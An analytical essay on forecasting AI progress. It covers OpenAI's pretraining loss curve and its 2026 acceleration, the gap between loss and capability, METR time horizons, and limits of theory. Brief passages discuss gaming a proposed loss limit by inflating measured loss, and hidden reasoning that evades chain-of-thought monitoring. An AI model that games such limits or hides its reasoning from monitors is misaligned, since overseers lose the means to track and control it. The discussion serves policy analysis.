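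It also matters how much loss was left to remove, which depends on the floor, E. Nobody knows E for OpenAI's code, and Pachocki himself lists this as a difficulty, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss if E were 0.6, but only about a quarter if E were 0.3.

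These calculations make it less surprising that a small change in loss came with a large change in ability, but they do not explain why the change was in mathematics. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the company's internal messages. Staff who had once worked in mathematics found this almost surreal, which suggests they had not expected it at that point.

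This fits Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The comment is a little unfair to outsiders, who could hardly make predictions about a scale that OpenAI had not published. People can also forecast when an ability will arrive without knowing the corresponding loss. But OpenAI had both the losses and the tests. Its forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 names no particular ability, so almost any impressive new one would count as confirming it. The forecast also rests on only a few earlier cases, in which people matched abilities to losses after seeing both.

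### Why the loss began to fall faster

OpenAI's losses began to fall faster in February 2026, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026) for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's models, excluding one unreleased model. The line falls by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one.

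The data cover only 13 models, so the exact ratio is uncertain. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even the low end is surprising, because the scaling law implies that steady growth in computation should bring smaller and smaller gains. Either OpenAI began to use much more computation, or its data and methods improved, or the figures are misleading.

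AI systems may have helped to improve the methods. 虎嗅网 reports that one researcher who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra credited a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's programming system, and that another had an idea that worked only after Codex suggested changes. OpenAI also found that in October 2026 its agents could complete 46% of tasks that would take a human researcher two to four hours, up from 23% in March. AI assistance is a better explanation for why the rapid fall continued than for why it began, because the models that the bend depends on came out of research done in early 2026 or before, when the agents were considerably weaker.

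METR has also studied AI assistance at Anthropic, whose models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR thinks AI assistance is probably an important cause but cannot rule out others. Outsiders cannot easily judge this conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have reached the same stage of reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor a year later. This explanation concerns overall ability, however, and cannot account for a faster fall in pretraining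 loss.

In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research coming together. The bend in METR's line falls at almost the same time. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that had accumulated in the meantime, and then used computing power it had not previously been able to use well.

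The long-run average supports this explanation. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or almost 0.06 a year. The recent rate is less than three times this average, and it looks so extreme in METR's analysis partly because the loss changed so little in the preceding years. Progress should slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog if gw is right, but there is less reason to expect a slowdown if AI assistance is the main cause. A few more models could help distinguish these explanations.

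The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, partly because OpenAI measures the loss on code and recent models train with a greater focus on code. These models could therefore have become much better at predicting OpenAI's test without improving as much on other text. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had only a small amount of suitable test data.

A change in the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, could also distort the curve. GPT-4o used a different tokenizer from GPT-4, and thezvi notes a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this. Suppose GPT-4 has a loss of 0.91 per token on a program of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer divides the same program into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well would look worse, with a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96, per token. This error could hide progress after GPT-4, making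 the earlier part of the curve too flat. It could not produce the later fall unless the tokenizer changed again.

Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published in December 2026 in reply to Pachocki, provide a partial check. The two companies use different test data, so people can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This makes it less likely that a quirk of OpenAI's small test set produced the whole effect. It does not answer Ord's objection about code, because Anthropic also measured its losses on its own code.

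Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of 19 open models on web text, code and a mixture of other data, all more recent than the models' training data. Models that predicted one kind well generally predicted the others well too. This makes Ord's worry less serious, though OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than the developers of those models did.

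The acceleration is therefore probably real, and much of it is probably OpenAI catching up. Elsewhere, larger training runs may not be the main cause. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He added that people tend to overestimate how much computation the models took.

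### Models with similar losses and different abilities

Long before Kaplan's figures appeared, a participant in the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* objected to judging language models by their loss, arguing that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Kaplan's figures show how far loss and ability can diverge. The table gives them as reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

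| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart. The similar losses are not very surprising, because reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss. If OpenAI built GPT-4o and o1 on the same base model, their losses would be equal by definition. GPT-4.5 is a more informative case because it was better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

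This is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, because they compared models trained on the same text with no differences in later training. Loss predicts ability well under those conditions, but poorly when some of the models have also learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning.

Loss and ability can also diverge in the other direction. If loss measured ability, OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining should have produced a similar bend in the general indexes of capability. Techkoll reports that two such indexes, Epoch AI's and METR's own, show no bend at that time. Researchers at METR suggest that ability depends on two things:

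- how well a model predicts each token;
- how effectively it uses many tokens, for example to work through a problem before it answers.

From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved mainly in the second way, which raised their scores but hardly changed their loss. In 2026 they improved much more in the first way. The indexes let models use many tokens, so they would combine both kinds of progress into a fairly steady trend. METR presents this only as a possible explanation in a research note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

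According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, although it helps greatly with many problems. 虎嗅网 describes an OpenAI study which found that models with lower losses can do more complex reasoning without writing out any steps. Loss may therefore be a better guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning than to what it can do with unlimited time. The ability to reason without written steps matters for safety because developers monitor many models by reading the steps they write.

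Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in their loss. He fitted a formula to the 19 open models, all of them reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026:

score = constant + (effect of loss) × loss + (effect of time) × release date

Ivanov used scores from Epoch AI's index and adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. This is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall.

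Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so loss is clearly informative. But an estimate from 19 models is rough, and restricting it to one developer's models can change it considerably. All 19 were reasoning models, so the data do not include the one-time gain from introducing large-scale reinforcement learning, like the one between GPT-4o and o1. Release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over time, which could include training aimed at the kinds of tests in the index.

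### Using loss as a limit

Developers may also change the relation between loss and ability if they have a reason to. Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that companies agree not to train models below certain levels of loss, or past limits on other measures, until they can better understand and monitor them. Kaplan welcomes the idea but objects to relying on loss. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable.

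He also argues that companies could make their losses look worse with almost no downside. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model never writes the letter "Z", so it gives every token containing it a probability of zero. Since −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, a single "Z" in the test text would make the model's loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Inspectors would easily notice this trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual tokenizer or a different training objective was an honest choice. A high loss is therefore good evidence of limited ability only if the developer was trying to make it low.

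Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues still favour limits on loss as one part of a broader agreement, but they find it plausible that later training alone could turn today's base models into an AI researcher better than any human.

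If Ivanov's estimate also held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. But his data come from a period when developers could also improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would probably put more money and computing power into the later stages, and models with the same loss might then improve faster than in his data.

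## What can be forecast without a theory

People who forecast losses and test scores extend patterns that they have noticed in earlier models. They have no theory that explains why networks learn what they do. This suggests an argument against all such forecasts:

1. Nobody derived the abilities of generative networks from a theory.
2. Nobody can predict what they cannot derive from a theory.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict that these systems will keep improving, or that they will stop.

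There is good support for the claim that nobody derived these abilities from a theory. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, points out that Claude Shannon wrote in 1948 about predicting the next letter of a text, yet in the following seven decades no theory predicted that a machine trained to do this would learn to reason and hold conversations. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are far more hopeful about theory but concede that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

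Pessimists who argue that progress must soon stall because nobody understands it are, like optimists, forecasting without a theory.

### Predicting from patterns that nobody can explain

People can make accurate predictions without a theory. In 1662 Robert Boyle reported that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure if the temperature stays the same. People could use this law to make accurate predictions long before physicists agreed, in the nineteenth century, that moving molecules explain it. Simon and colleagues compare the scaling laws of neural networks to simple empirical laws of this kind. For example, OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, although nobody could explain why the loss follows such a regular curve.

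The argument is right that without a theory, people can use a pattern but do not know how far it extends. Boyle's law shows this. At 20°C, carbon dioxide starts to turn into liquid at about 57 times normal air pressure, and further compression hardly raises the pressure. Measurements at low pressure give little hint of this change.

Trends in AI also break when the conditions behind them change. Cotra and Denain found a sharp acceleration in OpenAI's loss trend in early 2026, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend past that point would have been wrong within months. If gw is right that the company had just fixed its pretraining problems, its own researchers might have foreseen the change, but from their work rather than from the curve.

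How much the lack of a theory matters also depends on what people want to forecast. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, argues that models predictably become more capable as developers invest more, but that nobody can predict which specific abilities will appear. The first three GPT models had almost the same design, and the third took about 20,000 times as much computation to train as the first. He compares paying for a larger model to buying a "mystery box" that will almost certainly contain something valuable. The later work with hints and expert solutions shows that his view of specific abilities is too pessimistic for tasks that already have a test, though it remains fair for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

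### How far experts were surprised

*Language models surprised us*, Ajeya Cotra's 2023 article in Planned Obsolescence, reviews forecasts of AI progress. Its best evidence comes from a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021. The participants were superforecasters, people whose past predictions had been unusually accurate. Their questions included what the best AI scores would be a year later on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

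| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

Bowman notes that the forecasters had money at stake and access to experts. They had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the 2022 results were already well above what they had expected for 2024. Steinhardt had expected even less progress than they did.

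But the MATH result depended heavily on timing. Google published the winning model, Minerva, one day before the deadline. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. A forecast for a particular date can miss badly when progress comes in large steps, even if the forecaster has a fair idea of the general pace.

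Machine learning researchers have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, surveyed them about when AI would reach various milestones. Progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. For example, they expected AI to write Python code for standard sorting methods in about 2026, but it did so in 2021. In a second survey, researchers thought AI was still years from being able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT came out a few months later and could do so.

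Cotra's review is good evidence that experts underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022. It is weaker evidence that such progress is unpredictable, because the forecasters learned from their mistakes. In mid-2022 Steinhardt gave a range of likely scores for the following year. The results fell close to the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had no better theory of neural networks than in 2021, but he had seen how quickly scores could rise.

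Some errors also had nothing to do with theories of neural networks. In a late 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million. Cotra thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. That question is about how much companies will decide to spend, so even a complete theory of learning would not answer it.

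### Time horizons

Test scores are hard to forecast far ahead because, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, nobody has yet written tests difficult enough for future models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that can span easy and difficult tests, called the 50% time horizon. It is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

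METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. A curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

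where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model completes two-hour tasks 50% of the time, half-hour tasks 80% of the time and eight-hour tasks 20% of the time. The horizon measures difficulty and not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It is also an average over uneven results. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, but it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

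In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about one hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending this trend by 20 months, to November 2026, would have given a prediction of 2^(20/7), or about seven hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. The prediction would have been too low by a factor of almost four, and models reached 27 hours about 13 months earlier than the old trend implied. The trend was still a useful guide, even though nobody could explain it, because a forecast that progress would stop in March 2025 would have been too low by a factor of 27.

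The doubling time has changed, partly because the measurements have changed. METR revised its tasks in January 2026 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

| Models included | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

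Both columns show faster progress in recent years, so the new tasks did not create the acceleration, but they made it look larger because the estimates for GPT-4 fell and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The horizons are less certain than the rate at which they grow. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be affected if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, making those tasks seem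 shorter than they are, but this possibility is untested.

Forecasts based on this measure have been both too high and too low. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and she raised her forecast to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In November, METR measured 27 hours, which is much closer to her original forecast, though the comparison is imperfect because the tasks had changed again. The estimate that prompted her revision was a weak reason to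 abandon the trend, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, but she also cited agents that had completed much larger software projects.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

Even an accurate forecast of time horizons may poorly predict what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons on test tasks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He calculates that the leading model in September 2026 should have completed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. OpenAI's data suggest a length of about 12 minutes for its own research work, and Google's suggest about 9 minutes. The calculated horizon is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure.

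These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam derived the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons, and METR did not measure that figure. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of the tasks employees give a model are impossible, no model can reach 80%. The gap is smaller at about 50% success. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and that length is roughly a tenth of the longest horizon in METR's tests.

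A tenfold gap is still large, and other evidence suggests a cause. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, but real work often has neither. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test's automatic checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November study also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. Developers can easily use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so the trend may reflect what they have been able to reward. If so, it should continue only for such tasks, unless developers find good ways to reward judgment.

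### Choosing a curve

Even people who agree on the data can extend them in different ways. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted results that had not been used to fit them. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. The test worked as follows:

1. Fit each curve to the earliest results only.
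2. Use it to predict the results of the next six months, and record the error.
3. Add one more result to the data and repeat.
4. Compare the average errors.

Epoch AI compared ways to predict progress on its own index, METR's time horizons and two other indexes, one of mathematics and one of unusual machine learning tasks. On three of the four, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single line did best on the index of unusual tasks. In those tasks, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning.

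This is a much better test than asking which curve fits the past most closely, because a flexible curve can fit almost anything. But nobody could have used the winning curve before the break it describes, because there were no results from which to draw the second line until OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have drawn one line and predicted too little progress. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual indexes. Their forecasts are similar for the next six months but very different for the next five years, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

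Whether progress counts as accelerating also depends on the scale. A horizon that goes from one hour to two, four and eight grows exponentially in hours but linearly when measured in doublings. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. This makes it hard to establish that AI in general is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". Particular measures, such as the length of software tasks, can still be forecast, but the lack of such units is a reason not to treat those forecasts as forecasts of intelligence.

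### Forecasts of a ceiling

People have often predicted limits that models then passed. When Dan Hendrycks and others introduced the MATH test in 2021, they warned that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better methods as well as larger models. They were partly right, because Minerva relied on extra training on mathematical text and on writing out its steps, but it made that progress within only 18 months. In a spring 2022 survey that Bowman describes, 51% of language technology researchers agreed that some important problems in the field would require structure designed by experts, such as symbolic systems. The survey did not say which problems, so nothing has strictly refuted this view, but general-purpose networks have since solved many problems that seemed to need such structure.

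The belief that pretraining had reached its limit is a recent example. Raschka treats OpenAI's published losses as evidence against it. The belief fit OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025, but one company's slow progress was weak evidence of a general limit.

These failures do not show that there is no ceiling. If one exists, every forecast that places it too low will fail until models reach it. The trend is also of little use for detecting a ceiling, because growth towards one usually looks exponential at first. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a curve with a ceiling to its data.

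| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 5 | 32 hours | 31 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 | 128 hours | 114 hours | 56 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 506 hours | 91 hours |

After five periods, even the lowest ceiling shortens the horizon by only a quarter. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, so an ordinary error could hide a difference of that size. By the time the curves have clearly separated, the model with the low ceiling is more than halfway to that ceiling.

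### What lucky finds imply

Some past progress came from abilities and methods that people found by accident. How often this happened can provide a rough estimate of how often to expect it again, but it doesn't prove that such discoveries will continue or that they must stop.

Suppose people made six important lucky finds in the last four years. (This number is invented, and any real count would depend on what someone regards as important.) The average rate is 6/4, or 1.5 a year. If finds are independent of one another and the rate is steady, the chance of none in the next year is

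e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22, or 22%

If we divide the year into 100 equal parts, each with a 1.5% chance of a find, the chance that all 100 pass without one is 0.985 to the power of 100, which is also about 22%. The chance of at least one find is therefore about 78%.

Six finds are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 3.3 finds a year, so the chance of a year without any could be anywhere from 4% to 58%.

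The finds may not be independent either. GPT-3's release gave many people a new system to explore at the same time, and they soon discovered several of its abilities. If finds always came in pairs, six finds in four years would be only three lucky events. The chance of a year with no finds would then be e^(−0.75), or 47%, although the average number of finds per year would be the same.

The rate can also change. It would fall if people had already made the easy finds, and if it halved, the chance of a year without a find would again be 47%. The rate would rise with the number of people and programs searching, and if it doubled, that chance would fall to 5%. These two effects could also cancel out.

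Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR tentatively attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's contribution to research. But faster research does not necessarily lead to more accidental discoveries, because someone has to recognise that an unexpected result is valuable. The models' failure to design a single useful evaluation suggests that they are still weak at this kind of judgment. They may increase the number of experiments more than the number of discoveries, at least while people have to select the interesting results.

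Knowing the exact rate would not make it possible to predict what the next find will be. The calculation gives the same 78% whether the next find is a better prompt for word problems or an unexpected skill at cyberattacks. It also does not account for how much each find matters. Two years with one find each could differ enormously if one of the finds was as important as chain-of-thought reasoning.

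### Whether a theory is possible

Cheng argues that practice may permanently outrun theory. His main argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of readable rules that describes everything it does.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a kind of symbolic program popular in the 1980s.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
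5. Therefore, no set of readable rules can describe everything a language model does.

The argument fails because its fourth step is true only of the expert systems that people built. People wrote the rules for those systems by hand, usually after interviewing specialists, and the systems' failure shows how little people can write down this way. A larger set of rules can still match a language model, since a network's weights, together with the instructions for multiplying and adding them, are already such a set. A person can read each line, but there are far too many to understand as a whole. The obstacle is therefore size, and the question is whether shorter descriptions can capture what matters.

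Cheng replies that the difficulty is interdependence, not quantity. In butchering an ox, the best angle of the wrist depends on the force, the force depends on the gap between the bones, and all three change continuously together. He thinks separate words and rules cannot capture this. But physicists describe quantities that depend on one another continuously with a few written equations, as Newton did for planets that all attract each other. Cheng also cites Kurt Gödel's proof that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove every truth about itself, and concludes that a language model could not fully explain itself. But Gödel's result is about proofs and does not prevent a system from describing its own workings. For example, programmers can easily write a program that prints its own complete code.

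His historical argument is stronger. People improved steam engines before they had thermodynamics and farmed for ten thousand years before they had molecular biology. But Simon and colleagues use the steam engine to make the opposite point, since attempts to understand it led to a theory that explained much more than engines. That theory also gave engineers something that no record of past engines could have provided, a limit on efficiency:

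maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

A heat engine that runs between 450 and 300 kelvins can turn at most a third of its heat into work. No comparable result exists for the abilities of neural networks, so forecasts of a ceiling on those abilities have been little more than guesses.

Simon and colleagues believe that a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they call "learning mechanics", is already taking shape. They point out that network researchers have an advantage over most scientists because they can write down the exact rule by which a network changes and record every weight at every step. The obstacle is the complexity of the learning process and of the training data, which nobody has managed to characterise simply.

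This research has produced at least one useful prediction about how much each training step should change a network's weights. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs of strength 1, and one training step raises every weight by 0.001. The sum rises by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. In a network ten times as wide, the same step would raise the sum by 10, which could easily make training unstable, so the steps should be a tenth of the size. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others worked out a complete set of these rules from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. They then found good settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, which did better than OpenAI's original of that size.

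This success concerns how to train a large network, not what it will be able to do. Theorists have not yet had similar success in predicting abilities, or even the loss, since the exponents in the scaling laws still come from fitting curves to experiments. In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap by considering what happens to a network's performance as its size, data and training all grow without limit. They treat intelligence as emergent only if performance then settles at a definite value.

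Shu and colleagues' main condition for a limit to exist is stability. A network consists of many similar blocks, and each can enlarge or shrink the difference between two inputs. If each of 50 blocks doubled the difference, the network would multiply it by 2^50, or about a quadrillion, and deeper networks would behave even more erratically. Shu and colleagues prove that a limit exists only if, beyond some point, no block enlarges differences and the blocks become more and more alike. They conclude that models with GPT-2's design meet the conditions but models with GPT-1's design do not.

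This was not a forecast, since the GPT-2 design was seven years old and larger models of that kind were already known to work well. A better test would be to apply the conditions to new designs before anyone has trained large versions. The theory's definition of emergent intelligence also leaves out which abilities a network will gain, which is what most people want to know. Developers might learn from a stable limit that a design will keep improving with size, but not whether the network will learn to translate or to break into computers.

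Cheng's view has no better record of prediction. He expects that people will never fully explain these systems, but that expectation fits any period without a complete theory, and would also fit a very good theory that left out some details. Simon and colleagues do not hope for a complete explanation either. They want a theory of broad averages, and they compare a description of every detail to a map as large as the world. If they succeed, developers may be able to calculate a model's loss before training it and perhaps find out where the current trends end. To predict a particular ability, developers would also need to know how much each skill helps to predict the training text, which depends on what people have written.
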